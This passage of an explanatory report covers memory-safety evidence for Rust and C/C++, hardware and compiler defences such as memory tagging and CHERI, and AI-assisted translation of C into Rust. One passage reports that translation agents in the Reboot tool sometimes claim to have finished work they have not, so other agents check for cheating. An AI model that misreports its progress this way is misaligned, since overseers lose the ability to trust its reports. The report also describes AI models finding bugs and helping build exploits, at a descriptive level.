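The comparison was observational, and Google was assessing its own decision. Much of the Rust code is new, while many C++ changes modify old programs, where it is easier to break something. Rust's advantage in review time grew between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep speculates may be because the team was becoming more experienced. An organisation that starts with no Rust programmers can expect a slower first year or two. Still, the data show no sign of a lasting disadvantage to writing new code in a memory-safe language.

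### Memory errors that still occurred

The kernel flaw of December 2025 was in a Rust version of Binder, the component Android programs use to exchange messages. As MITRE's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) explains, Binder keeps a list in which each item holds pointers to its neighbours. An unsafe block removes an item from the list. According to a comment next to the block, this is safe because the item is always either in its owner's list or in no list.

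That was wrong because, when Binder released a node, it locked the list, moved all the items to a temporary list, unlocked the original and then worked through the temporary one. Meanwhile, another thread could run the unsafe block on one of those items. Both threads could then change the same pointers at once, corrupting them and crashing the kernel. The compiler did not catch this data race because it happened through an unsafe block.

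Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, wrote that the flaw behind the first CVE for Rust code in the kernel only caused a crash and did not let an attacker exploit the corrupted memory. He added that the kernel team had issued 159 other CVEs the same day for fixes in the C code. That comparison overstates Rust's advantage, because almost all of the kernel is still in C. According to LWN's *Quotes of the week*, he expects Rust to remove large numbers of kernel vulnerabilities as its use grows, though he does not consider it a "silver bullet".

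Red Hat's *Bug 2507104 (CVE-2026-64469)* (2026) describes a use-after-free in Android's older Binder, which is written in C. When a thread exits, it goes through its list of pending transactions, while another process that is shutting down may be freeing some of them. The C and Rust versions failed in much the same situation, with one thread cleaning up data that another was still using. But a reviewer of the C version has to check every line that touches the shared data, whereas in the Rust version the mistaken assumption was written next to a block marked `unsafe`.

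A later flaw in the Rust Binder is harder to classify because a logic error, a missing ownership check, led to an unauthorised memory write. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43434*, Binder could use a region of memory after a program had closed it and put another region at the same address. A local attacker could then write to pages that should have been read-only and, with a second vulnerability, might gain higher privileges.

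The most worrying case involves a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps different customers' virtual computers apart on one physical machine in a data centre. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's AI model had found an out-of-bounds write in a monitor written in a memory-safe language. The error, again in an unsafe operation, let a malicious customer write outside their virtual computer to the monitor's own memory. The customer could easily crash the host this way, but the model failed to produce a working exploit that did more.

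Carlini and colleagues did not name the program. On the same day, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) announced an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor, which is written in Rust. The record in the GCVE vulnerability database credits Anthropic with finding it. This is probably the same flaw, though neither company has confirmed that. AWS rated the danger somewhat higher than Carlini and colleagues did, warning that an attacker with full control of a virtual machine might be able to run code on the host.

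In the CrabbyAVIF, Binder-list and virtual-machine cases, the error was in unsafe Rust or another unsafe operation. This fits the guarantee that safe code gives, and it means defenders know where to look. Even a small amount of unsafe code can matter a great deal, because a single error in a virtual machine monitor's unsafe code may break the separation between all the customers on a machine.

### Logic errors in safe code

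The same Rust component had logic errors. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64466* describes how the Rust Binder failed to clear a listener when it removed a node. The two objects kept referring to each other, so the kernel never released their memory. Enough repetitions could exhaust the system's resources. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64467* describes a miscalculated memory offset on 32-bit systems, which made Binder's record of what was still in use inaccurate and could cause it to release resources too early.

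A more serious example is a flaw in Zebra, a Rust program that helps run the Zcash cryptocurrency network. The security company Wiz reports that an outsider could crash any up-to-date Zebra node in its default Linux configuration by announcing one invalid transaction. Zebra mishandled two ways of writing the same network address, and its settings made the whole program stop at the resulting error. The attacker needed no password or money and could repeat the attack after every restart.

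In *rust-in-peace*, the security researcher Sergei G (2026) ran AI agents against popular Rust libraries and several larger programs to see how common such flaws are. By August 2026 he had 63 findings that he could reproduce with a working demonstration, and maintainers had fixed or otherwise resolved 33 of the problems he reported. Two of the bugs were in Chromium's Rust image-handling code, and three were in text-layout libraries. Some findings were memory errors, including miscalculated numbers that reached unsafe code. Others were crashes, inputs that made a program run extremely slowly, and ordinary logic errors.

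Sergei G did not publish a count for each kind, so his results don't show whether memory errors were rare. But they show that replacing a C++ parser with a Rust one still leaves work for security teams. He also points out that a library fix may take a long time to reach users if other libraries depend on that library, because each has to adopt the new version first.

### Do AI bug-finders change the decay argument?

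The decay rate is a record of how fast people and their tools have found flaws so far. AI may change that rate, and it matters who benefits. Suppose defenders find a given old flaw at a rate d and attackers at a rate a. The chance that the attackers find it first is

a / (a + d).

If defenders find flaws nine times as fast as attackers, attackers find 10% of flaws first. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, that share stays at 10%, although the flaws are found sooner. If only the attackers become ten times faster, their share rises to 53%. Code that was fairly safe because few people examined it can therefore become dangerous even if the code itself doesn't change.

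Finding a flaw first helps defenders only once they have fixed it. Alexopoulos and colleagues measured each flaw's lifetime up to the fix in the project's code. AI has so far sped up discovery more than repair. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, partly because people had to check the reports before sending them on.

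Many of these flaws were 10 or 20 years old. One in OpenBSD had survived for 27 years, and one in the video library FFmpeg for 16. These ages are consistent with exponential decay, because with an average lifetime of 4.1 years about 9% of flaws should survive for ten years, and a large old project has had many flaws. Researchers also like to report the oldest ones. A proper test of the decay argument would compare the ages of all the flaws an AI system finds with the age of the code it searched.

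The FFmpeg case even supports part of Google's argument, because changing old code can introduce vulnerabilities. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code around it.

Fuzzing, an earlier technique for testing software automatically with generated inputs, offers a precedent. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected it to produce a burst of old flaws in the Linux kernel, then a fall in flaw lifetimes once testers had cleared the backlog. They saw no distinct burst and no fall in lifetimes. New fuzzing methods kept uncovering old flaws, including batches in the kernel's USB code in 2017 and 2019. The researchers suggest that the burst may have lasted a long time because better tools kept arriving. Many bugs that fuzzers found never received a CVE, so the study may have missed some of the benefit.

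AI bug-finders could repeat this pattern on a larger scale by reaching flaws that earlier methods would rarely have found. Writing new code in safe languages would still make sense, because no AI system can find a flaw that nobody introduced, but the case for leaving old C and C++ alone and waiting would be weaker. A defender who relied on a six-year decay might face an attacker able to search the whole backlog in months, and would then need to protect or replace externally reachable old code much sooner than Google's simulation assumed.

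## Can existing C code be protected without rewriting it?

Developers can often protect existing C code faster than they can replace it. Some measures change the processor so that it catches a bad memory access as it happens. Others change the compiler or the libraries, put risky code in a sandbox, or delete code that nobody needs. A few guarantee that a given kind of error cannot do harm. The rest only make exploits harder to build, which may not stop an attacker with plenty of cheap skilled labour.

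### Memory tagging

Arm, whose processor designs most phones use, published its Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in 2019. The processor keeps a four-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15, for each 16-byte piece of memory. When a program requests memory, the memory manager (or *allocator*) chooses a tag, attaches it to the memory and puts a copy in the unused top bits of the pointer. The processor compares the two tags on every access. If they differ, it reports an error, and the operating system can stop the program.

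In the earlier use-after-free example, the program released a session's memory but kept the old pointer. With tagging, the allocator gives the memory a new tag when it reuses it, so the old pointer no longer matches. But there are only 2⁴ = 16 possible tags. If the allocator picks them at random, the new tag equals the old one with a probability of

1/16 = 6.25%,

and the bad access goes through. For overflows the allocator can do better by always giving neighbouring objects different tags. An overflow into the next object then always fails, while an unchecked index that reaches a more distant object still has a 1 in 16 chance.

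An attacker who must match three independent tags by chance would succeed, on average, only once in 4,096 attempts. But if a server restarts after each crash and the attacker needs just one match, ten attempts give a 48% chance of success. Each failed guess causes a crash that defenders could notice, but an attacker who finds a way to read the tags doesn't need to guess.

Tagging also misses errors inside a single object. In the earlier account record, a nine-letter name overwrote the `is_admin` flag next to it. The name and the flag share one tag, so the processor would allow the write every time.

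### Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

In September 2025 Apple introduced the most thorough use of memory tagging so far, in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. As Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains, the system (MIE) starts with software allocators that group objects by type, which makes it hard for an attacker to get a text message placed where a function's address used to be. Apple brought the kernel's version to iPhones in iOS 15, and The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?* (2025) estimates that 95% of iOS kernel code used it by iOS 16. The new allocators are at least as fast as the old ones, according to Apple, but they can only separate whole pages of memory, 16 kilobytes each on iOS, so Apple uses tags to protect smaller objects within a group.

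Apple found Arm's original design too weak for defence and worked with Arm on an enhanced version. The original has a mode that reports a mismatch only after a delay, which gives an attacker time to act, so Apple always uses the immediate mode. The original also doesn't check accesses to untagged memory, such as global variables. The enhanced version makes it much harder for an overflow in tagged memory to reach that untagged memory. Other parts of MIE keep the tags secret, including from speculative-execution attacks, which infer hidden data from the side effects of instructions the processor runs early in case they are needed.

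Apple describes the effect of Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on speed as minimal but gives no figure. It devoted chip area, processor speed and memory to the feature. Arm's tags use four bits for every 16 bytes, so tagging all of a device's memory would take up about 3% of it. MIE protects the kernel and more than 70 other system processes, and outside developers can switch it on for their own apps.

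Apple's own attack researchers tried to rebuild real exploit chains, in which each exploit uses the access gained by the last, but could not get any to work against MIE, even after swapping in new bugs. Apple acknowledges that MIE does not stop overflows within one object, though it considers them extremely rare. Apple was testing its own product, so the results deserve some caution, but a little outside evidence supports them. Elcomsoft sells tools for extracting data from phones, so it has a commercial interest in getting past such protections. It reports in *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* that its extraction software works on older Apple chips but fails on those with MIE.

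### Attacks on MIE since its release

Researchers at the security company Calif bypassed MIE on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. Calif's *First public kernel memory corruption* describes an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of the computer. It combines two vulnerabilities and is a data-only attack, like overwriting the `is_admin` flag. A researcher found the bugs on 25 April 2026, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview helped to find the bugs and develop the exploit. It found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known classes, but Calif says that human expertise was important for bypassing a protection as new as MIE.

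Calif turned to phones in October. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026) reports that the team took over an iPhone 18 Pro at a conference in Paris and kept control after a restart. A week later the team broke into the iPhone Duo through Signal and iMessage on the day it went on sale. Apple fixed most of the flaws on 26 October, ten days after the Paris demonstration. Calif has not published how the phone attacks work, so outsiders cannot tell whether they defeat the tags or rely on errors that tags don't catch.

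MIE still seems worth having. Apple said it knew of no real attacks using any of the 163 flaws that the October update fixed, and attackers have had easier targets. The Hacker News' *DarkSword iOS Exploit Kit Uses 6 Flaws, 3 Zero-Days* (2026) describes a kit that several groups had used since at least November 2025 against iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Most of the six flaws it exploits were memory errors. According to Apple research cited by Calif, MIE disrupts that kit and every other public exploit chain for modern iOS.

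A misaligned AI would be a harder test of MIE. Apple's case is partly economic, because attackers who are blocked at one step usually have to start again with new bugs, which is expensive. AI systems that find bugs quickly reduce that expense. With an AI model's help, Calif's experts needed less than a week against a defence that Apple had spent five years building. MIE therefore probably gives defenders more time, but they would be unwise to treat memory errors on these devices as a solved problem.

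### CHERI

CHERI, a hardware design developed largely at the University of Cambridge, replaces ordinary pointers with *capabilities*. A capability holds an address, the limits of the memory it may reach, and permissions such as reading or writing. SCI Semiconductor's *CHERIoT and Rust on ICENI* (2026) explains that the processor checks these limits and permissions on every access, and that programs cannot forge a capability. To prevent forgery, the processor marks each valid capability in memory with a hidden bit. If a program writes ordinary data over a capability, the processor clears the bit and no longer accepts the stored value as a pointer.

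In the earlier `greet` function, a long input filled an eight-byte buffer and overwrote the return address. On a CHERI processor, the pointer to the buffer covers only those eight bytes, so the program stops when it tries to write a ninth. Even if an attacker could overwrite the return address, doing so would clear its hidden bit, and the processor would not jump there. Neither check relies on a random tag, so repeating the attack doesn't help. The checks also apply to unsafe Rust and to C libraries that Rust programs call.

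Limits on an address range do not record whether an object still exists. To stop a use-after-free, software has to find and cancel old capabilities before the allocator reuses the memory. The usual limits also do not protect the `is_admin` flag, because they cover the whole account record. A compiler can narrow them to one field, but this breaks some legitimate C programs.

A capability takes 16 bytes on a 64-bit processor, compared with 8 for an ordinary pointer, so programs with many pointers need more memory and may run more slowly. Developers also have to recompile their code and correct any parts that treat pointers as plain numbers. That is far less work than a rewrite. *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly and Amar, 2021) called rewriting all of Microsoft's code too costly.

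Microsoft's security team reviewed every memory-safety vulnerability reported to it in 2019 and concluded that CHERI, together with other mitigations, would have reliably stopped at least two thirds of them (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020, *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*). CHERI did very well against spatial errors, but its protection against temporal errors and type confusion needed more work, and the team wrote exploits for some of the remaining gaps. If memory errors make up 70% of a system's flaws, stopping two thirds of them leaves 53% of all flaws, compared with 30% if every memory error were stopped.

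CHERIoT, a newer version of CHERI for small devices, adds reliable protection against use-after-free. According to CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), written by a co-founder of the manufacturer, SCI Semiconductor, the first chip of this kind came back from the factory in early 2026. It runs at up to 250 MHz, which is fast enough for a sensor or an industrial controller but not for a phone. Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026) reports that by September the company had 35 employees and orders worth more than £2 million.

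Larger processors are further behind. Arm produced a fast CHERI chip in 2022, but only for a limited run of demonstration boards, according to Microsoft's *An armful of CHERIs* (2022). Codasip's larger design is available in a development kit that imitates the processor on a reprogrammable chip, according to CHERI Alliance's *Codasip Powers UK Digital Security by Design Innovation Contracts with CHERI Technology*. LLVM's *Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026) shows that developers of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, were still working from a draft of the CHERI standard for RISC-V processors in May 2026.

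The industry assessment *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (CHERI Alliance, 2026) found that most adoption still consisted of evaluation, prototypes and early pilots. The UK is funding four projects to bring CHERI into real products. One is for a device that protects the displays of high-security workstations (Ravishankar, *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme*, 2026). CHERI offers stronger protection than tagging, but almost none of the C code that attackers can reach today runs on it.

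### Recompiling C with checks

Fil-C, a compiler by Filip Pizlo, gives C and C++ programs similar protection on ordinary processors. It keeps a hidden record of which object each pointer may access, and adds a check before each access. A garbage collector prevents old pointers from reaching memory that has been reused for something else. Many programs need few or no changes, and Fil-C has no unsafe mode for switching off the checks. It does not separate the fields within an object, so it would not stop the `is_admin` overflow either.

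Some programs compiled with Fil-C run almost as fast as before, but others take about four times as long. That slowdown may be acceptable for a login service that spends most of its time waiting for users, but not for a video decoder. Developers also have to recompile every library the program uses, and defenders must trust Fil-C's own compiler and run-time code.

Checks that slow programs less also cover fewer errors. C++ programs often store lists in containers from the standard library, and a hardened version of that library checks each index before using it. Google reported in *Retrofitting Spatial Safety to Hundreds of Millions of Lines of C++* (2024) that these checks slowed its server software by 0.3% on average and uncovered more than 1,000 bugs. They don't cover pointers the program handles directly, and most don't address use-after-free errors.

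A common C compiler setting called `_FORTIFY_SOURCE` replaces functions such as `strcpy` with versions that check the size of the destination when the compiler can work it out. At its second level, the setting would catch the overflow into `is_admin` because the compiler knows that the name field has eight bytes. Tagging, Fil-C and CHERI in its usual form would all miss this error. Elsewhere in the same program, the compiler may not know the destination's size, and then the check does nothing.

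Hardened allocators take even less effort, since many programs can use one without changing their source code. Like Apple, Android has one, called Scudo, which made the CrabbyAVIF overflow harmless on many phones. Hardened allocators disrupt common ways of exploiting memory errors, but the errors remain, and an attacker may find another way to exploit them.

### Sandboxing one library

A browser uses dozens of C and C++ libraries to process fonts, images and sound from untrusted sources. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to isolate these libraries. The paper's tool, RLBox, can compile a library through WebAssembly, a format that restricts code to its own region of memory. If an attacker corrupts the library's memory, the damage stays in that region.

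The attacker could still make the library return a harmful value, for example a false length that causes the browser itself to read past the end of a buffer. RLBox therefore marks everything that comes back from the library as *tainted*, and the C++ compiler rejects code that uses a tainted value before checking it. The developer has to write the check, and a careless check can let a harmful value through.

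The researchers found that pages loaded only slightly slower. Mozilla first used the method for a font library and extended it in late 2021 to others, including a spelling checker. If the sandbox and the checks are correct, memory errors in these libraries can't corrupt the rest of the browser. An attacker can still control what these libraries produce, such as the text that appears on the page.

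### Removing code and closing services

In *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring* (2013), Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues recorded which parts of the Linux kernel real servers used during normal work, then automatically built versions without most of the rest. This *debloating* cut the attack surface by about 50% to 85%, measured by reachable code rather than exploitable flaws. The remaining code is no safer than before, and a recording may miss a function the server rarely needs, such as recovery from a failed disk.

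Apple's Lockdown Mode reduces an iPhone's attack surface by blocking most types of message attachment and some complex web features, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026). In March 2026 Apple said it knew of no successful spyware attack on a device in this mode, though that doesn't rule out undiscovered attacks. In November Calif showed an iPhone 18 Pro that it had broken into with Lockdown Mode on. Appleosophy's *Can Lockdown Mode still protect your iPhone?* (2026) reports that the owner only had to accept a malicious PDF through AirDrop, Apple's file-sharing feature.

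Closing a service to the internet blocks some attacks that none of the memory protections stop. If outsiders cannot connect to a router's remote maintenance page, they can't directly exploit its logic errors or log in there with a leaked password. An administrator can often close a service in minutes, if someone knows it is running.

### How soon each measure reaches running systems

| Measure | Protection against memory errors | Cost in speed | How it arrives |
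|---|---|---|---|
| Memory tagging | Certain for overflows into neighbours with different tags, otherwise mostly a matter of chance | Minimal, according to Apple | New device |
| CHERI | Guaranteed for access outside an object, and for use-after-free with added support | Depends on chip and program | New device and recompiled software |
| Fil-C | Guaranteed for access outside an object and use-after-free | Up to about four times slower | Software update |
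| Hardened C++ library | Guaranteed for the operations it checks | About 0.3% at Google | Software update |
| Hardened allocator | Makes exploitation harder | Little or none for Apple's | Software update |
| Library sandbox | Guaranteed to contain the damage if sandbox and checks are correct | Small in Firefox | Software update |
| Removing code or services | Complete for what is gone, none for the rest | None | Settings change or software update |

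Suppose organisations replace a fifth of their machines each year, and a new chip makes each machine a hundred times less likely to be exploited. After two years, 40% of machines have the chip, and the average chance of exploitation has fallen by about 40%. A recompiled program that only halves the chance, but reaches 90% of machines in its first year, lowers the average by 45%. The chip overtakes it early in the third year and lowers the average by 79% after four. Defenders can use both, but only the recompiled program would help much against an AI attacker that arrived next year.

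The average also obscures the machines that neither measure reaches. Older iPhones show how this gap develops. iTnews reports that Apple fixed a memory error that attackers had already exploited on newer iPhones in September 2026, and on models from 2018 four weeks later. Those older phones cannot run the current version of iOS, and their chips will never support MIE. Once a device's maker stops issuing updates altogether, its owner can usually only close services, restrict who can connect, or replace it.

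## Can AI translate old C code into safe Rust?

Organisations that still maintain their C programs can also rewrite them. Microsoft's security team considered rewriting all of the company's code too costly because it needed so much skilled labour, but language models may change that. The think tank IFP wants to use them to translate widely used open-source libraries into Rust, a project it calls the "Great Refactor". Google already runs one small library that a model translated and engineers corrected. Models can also turn much larger C programs into Rust that compiles, but the results so far have contained mistakes that people had to find and fix.

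### Information missing from C code

To check a program, the Rust compiler needs to know who owns each piece of memory, how long each reference stays in use and whether two references can overlap. C programmers need to know this too, but the language gives them nowhere to write it down. Take this declaration:

```c
char *get_name(struct user *u);
```

Suppose a C function returns the address of some text. The caller must free the text if it is a fresh copy, but not if it belongs to a user record. Rust normally uses `&str` for borrowed text and `String` for an owned copy, so a translator has to work out which is right from the function's body, its callers or a comment.

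A C pointer also doesn't show how much memory it points to. An `int *` may point to a single number or to the first of a thousand, and a `void *` doesn't give the type either. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes a record with a field declared as `void *hash_table`. To learn what kind of table it is, a translator has to find a function elsewhere in the program that converts the pointer before using it. If the translator guesses wrong, every function that uses the record may need rewriting.

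Some common C techniques have no direct counterpart in safe Rust. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, give the example of mujs, a JavaScript interpreter. On an error, the C code can jump out of several functions at once. In the Rust version, each function returns the error to its caller, so the translation changes functions throughout the program.

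### Two translations of one function

This C function swaps two numbers without using a third variable:

```c
void swap(unsigned *a, unsigned *b) {
    *a = *a + *b;
    *b = *a - *b;
    *a = *a - *b;
}
```

If the numbers are 3 and 5, the first becomes 8, then the second becomes 3, and finally the first becomes 5. But if both pointers hold the same address, the middle line subtracts a number from itself, and the function leaves a zero at that address.

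C2Rust, a tool developed by the companies Immunant and Galois, translates C by fixed rules. Its output for this function looks roughly like this:

```rust
pub unsafe extern "C" fn swap(a: *mut u32, b: *mut u32) {
    *a = (*a).wrapping_add(*b);
    *b = (*a).wrapping_sub(*b);
    *a = (*a).wrapping_sub(*b);
}
```

The translation behaves like the original, including the zero. It also follows raw pointers, so it is no safer than the C. Galois' *Using GPT-4 to Assist in C to Rust Translation* explains that such code is still useful because programmers can replace it with safe Rust bit by bit and run the tests as they go.

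A language model would more probably write what a Rust programmer would:

```rust
pub fn swap(a: &mut u32, b: &mut u32) {
    std::mem::swap(a, b);
}
```

This version is safe and easy to read, but the compiler rejects the call `swap(&mut list[i], &mut list[j])` because it cannot verify that `i` and `j` differ. The model would then probably use Rust's built-in method, `list.swap(i, j)`. When `i` equals `j`, the C program sets the item to zero, while the Rust program leaves it unchanged. Although the zero was probably an unnoticed bug, the translation would break any other part of the program that depends on it, and a test that only swaps different items would not reveal the problem.

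*C2SaferRust* (2025) combines the two methods. C2Rust first converts the whole project, then a language model rewrites the result in small pieces, which are checked by tests. Larson's *Translating C to Rust* (2025) also favoured a hybrid, with C2Rust's output as the baseline for testing each rewrite. Models needed this support at the time. On CRUST-Bench, a set of 100 C projects with hand-written Rust interfaces and tests, OpenAI's o1 solved 15% of the tasks at the first attempt and 37% after repairs.

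### How a translation pipeline works

Most newer tools let the model write Rust directly from the C, but use ordinary software to control the process. One example is IDEAS, which Intel developed for TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

IDEAS first splits the program into functions, data structures and global variables, and sorts them so that each comes after the items it depends on. Items that depend on each other in a circle have to stay together. Wang and colleagues' tool, Reboot, splits programs by feature instead. It cut mujs down in 16 steps to an interpreter that could only print text, translated that, and then restored the features one at a time. Every stage was a complete, testable program. Splitting by feature suits interpreters, where one feature, such as regular expressions (a notation for searching text), may involve code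 in many files.

The next step is to make sense of the pointers. Rustine, a tool presented by Dehghan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust*, simplifies the C code before any model translates it. Where a pointer moves through memory, Rustine leaves the pointer in place and adds a counter:

```c
sum += *w++ * x;           // before: w moves to the next number
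sum += w[i] * x;  i += 1;  // after: w stays and i counts
```

The second form translates easily into a Rust list with an index that the program can check at run time. Rustine runs the C program's tests after these changes and undoes a change if the tests fail. IDEAS leaves the C code unchanged and searches it for the functions that reveal most about a data structure, starting with those that use `void` pointers.

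The model then receives one item to translate, examples of how the C program uses it, and the relevant Rust code written so far. For most existing functions it receives only the signature, which gives the function's inputs and outputs, because in Rust the signature contains everything that matters for memory safety. The model cannot run code or decide what to translate next.

The compiler then checks the result. IDEAS begins each translated file with the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, so the model cannot avoid a compiler error by adding an unsafe block. If the code doesn't compile, IDEAS prompts the model again. *SafeTrans*, by Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, uses a similar loop of translation and repair. The ban does not extend to Rust's standard library. In *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, Bae (2026) reports memory-safety bugs in that library, including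 some that safe code can trigger.

Finally, the pipeline tests the new code against the old. The rest of the program is still in C, so IDEAS puts a thin wrapper of unsafe Rust around each translated function and links it back into the C program. If the mixed program fails a test, IDEAS translates the function again from scratch. Once everything is in Rust, the wrappers can be removed, but then other C programs can no longer call the library.

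Existing tests often miss unusual inputs. Developers can add differential fuzzing, feeding the same generated inputs to the C and Rust versions and looking for different behaviour. Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, did this for a parser from the Linux kernel. The C parser first counts the records in its input to decide how much memory to request, then writes the records there. A known vulnerability arose because the count could differ from the number of records written. The company kept both steps in the code it tested. If it had given the parser a very large buffer instead, the flaw could not have occurred and the test would not have covered it.

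### Google's rewrite of giflib

giflib is a C library of about 3,000 lines that reads and writes GIF images. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how the company used AI to rewrite it in Rust. According to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, two engineers gave the code to Google's model Gemini and kept the original function names, so that existing programs could use the new version unchanged. Gemini sped up the work a great deal, but the engineers had to correct its handling of ownership and lifetimes, especially where the Rust code exchanges pointers with C. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) likewise concludes that such translations still need human oversight.

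Google then decoded more than 30 million real GIF files with both versions and checked that the images matched bit for bit. It also ran a fuzzer for six days, which tried 200 million inputs. The tests revealed two problems, both in the original C. The decompressor mishandled an unusual case, and an earlier fix to the library had introduced a write past the end of a buffer. Differential fuzzing can find errors in either version, because a disagreement shows only that at least one is wrong.

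Outside researchers later reported the buffer error publicly as CVE-2026-26740. 何 reports that Google's servers were already running the Rust version by then, so the flaw did not affect them. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-26740 giflib* (2026) dates its record of the flaw to 18 March 2026. Debian's *CVE-2026-26740* explains that a function overwrites a block of image data without checking the block's size, which lets a remote attacker crash the program. It lists three released versions of Debian's operating system as vulnerable, with the fix only in versions still under development. Google has published the Rust code as giflib-rs, but other organisations will benefit only if they adopt it.

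The Rust version was about as fast as the C. Google also removed the operating-system sandbox it had used to isolate image decoding, which shortened the slowest requests. The faster requests partly make up for the effort of a rewrite, but without the sandbox, a mistake in the unsafe code that connects the library to C programs could do more damage. That risk seems acceptable for 3,000 lines that Google has tested this thoroughly, but it would be harder to justify for a large translation with weaker tests.

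### Results on larger programs

| Tool | Programs | Tests passed | Unsafe code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rustine (November 2025) | 23 programs, 27 to 13,200 lines | 87% of individual checks | Less than with six earlier tools |
| Reboot (June 2026) | 6 interpreters, 6,000 to 23,000 lines | 100% of the tests supplied, 62% to 92% of unseen tests | Aims for none |
| IDEAS (August 2026) | 80 test projects, 150 to 3,000 lines | 99.4% of tests, and every test in 75 projects | None, apart from wrappers for C |
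| IDEAS (August 2026) | libgit2, about 112,000 lines | Some commands crashed until a developer repaired them | None |

Rustine translated all 23 C programs it was tested on into Rust that compiled, without human help. The translations passed 1,063,099 of 1,221,192 checks, or 87%. That figure pools all the programs, so it mostly reflects those with the most checks. Where a translation still failed, developers using Rustine's debugging support took 4.5 hours on average to finish it. Rustine uses an inexpensive model for most of the work and a stronger one only after a failure, so a translation cost $0.48 on average. Translating a single 2,937-line program with an earlier system, Syzygy, cost about $800.

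MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the tools in the TRACTOR programme, and its staff put together the 80 test projects. These concentrate on features that make translation hard, such as `void` pointers, manual memory management and comparisons between addresses. Intel ran IDEAS on them with two models:

| Model | Projects passing every test, without test feedback | With test feedback |
|---|---|---|
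| GPT-5.4 | 63 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 of 80 | 75 of 80 |

With feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed only 0.6% of the individual tests, but those failures affected 6% of the projects. The project failure rate is more useful to defenders, because one wrong function can make a library unusable. The feedback came from expert-written tests, so the scores in the last column may be too high if the same tests were used for grading. These projects also differ from those in CRUST-Bench, so the 37% and 94% scores are not directly comparable, but easier projects alone are unlikely to explain such a large improvement in about 15 months.

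Much more can go wrong in a larger program. Intel had IDEAS translate an example program for libgit2, a library that implements the version-control system Git, without running its tests. Translating about 4,600 items cost an average of 55 cents each, or roughly $2,500 in total. The largest group of items that all depended on each other contained 133. Claude Opus 4.6 got every item to compile within five attempts, and the resulting 116,000 lines contained no unsafe blocks.

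The program compiled and could display its help text, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. In one place the translation compared the addresses of two values instead of their contents, so the comparison always failed. The model had also left several file functions as placeholders that did nothing useful. A developer using an AI coding assistant fixed these problems in eight hours, for another $6.50. Afterwards the program completed its official benchmark without crashing, and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own source code. This is a good result for so little money, but these checks covered only part of what libgit2 does.

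Reboot sits between these in size and gives the best evidence on how translations handle unfamiliar inputs. Its agents sometimes claim to have finished when they have not, so it uses other agents to run the tests, review the code and look for cheating. Translating each interpreter took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780. A person had to step in between one and 11 times, for about five minutes each time. All six translations passed every test available to Reboot, but they failed between 8% and 38% of the tests that Wang and colleagues had withheld from it. Most also ran more slowly than the C, typically taking 1.28 to 1.51 times as long.

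### Bun and Ladybird

The port of Bun is much larger than any of these, but it started from Zig, a newer low-level language, rather than C. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In 2026 Jarred Sumner and Dylan Conway ported it to Rust with extensive help from AI. They reportedly turned 535,000 lines of Zig into about 780,000 lines of Rust in 11 days for $165,000, although another account gives about a million lines in six days. By the first figures, each line of Zig cost about 31 cents to port, compared with 2.3 cents for each line of C in Intel's libgit2 experiment, which had not yet produced a working program. Anthropic owns Bun and sells AI coding tools, so it has a commercial interest in the port's success.

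Zig source code contains some of the information that C lacks. Its slices store a length with the address, and its types show which pointers may be null. Like C, though, it leaves the programmer to manage lifetimes. Bun's developers also knew the code well and kept its architecture and data structures, whereas the people who wrote much of the old C code are no longer available. The port shows that AI can help a team move a very large program to another language quickly, but not that it could do the same for a neglected C library.

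Its effect on security is also unclear, because that depends on how much of the new code is unsafe and on which C and C++ libraries Bun still includes. A Rust program that calls a C library remains exposed to memory errors in that library. For example, IBTimes UK's *Google's Brotli Bug Could Let Hackers Hijack Apps, Crash Servers* lists Bun among the programs affected by a serious memory error in Brotli, Google's data-compression library, but doesn't distinguish between Bun's Zig and Rust versions.

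Ladybird, a web browser under development, is moving from C++ to Rust in smaller steps. Root.cz's *Prohlížeč Ladybird plánuje přejít z C++ na Rust, práce urychlují AI systémy* reports that its developers used two AI coding tools to produce about 25,000 lines of Rust for the browser's JavaScript engine. They admit that the code still resembles C++, and they plan to improve it gradually. They intend to move the whole browser to Rust eventually.

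### Does passing the tests mean the programs are equivalent?

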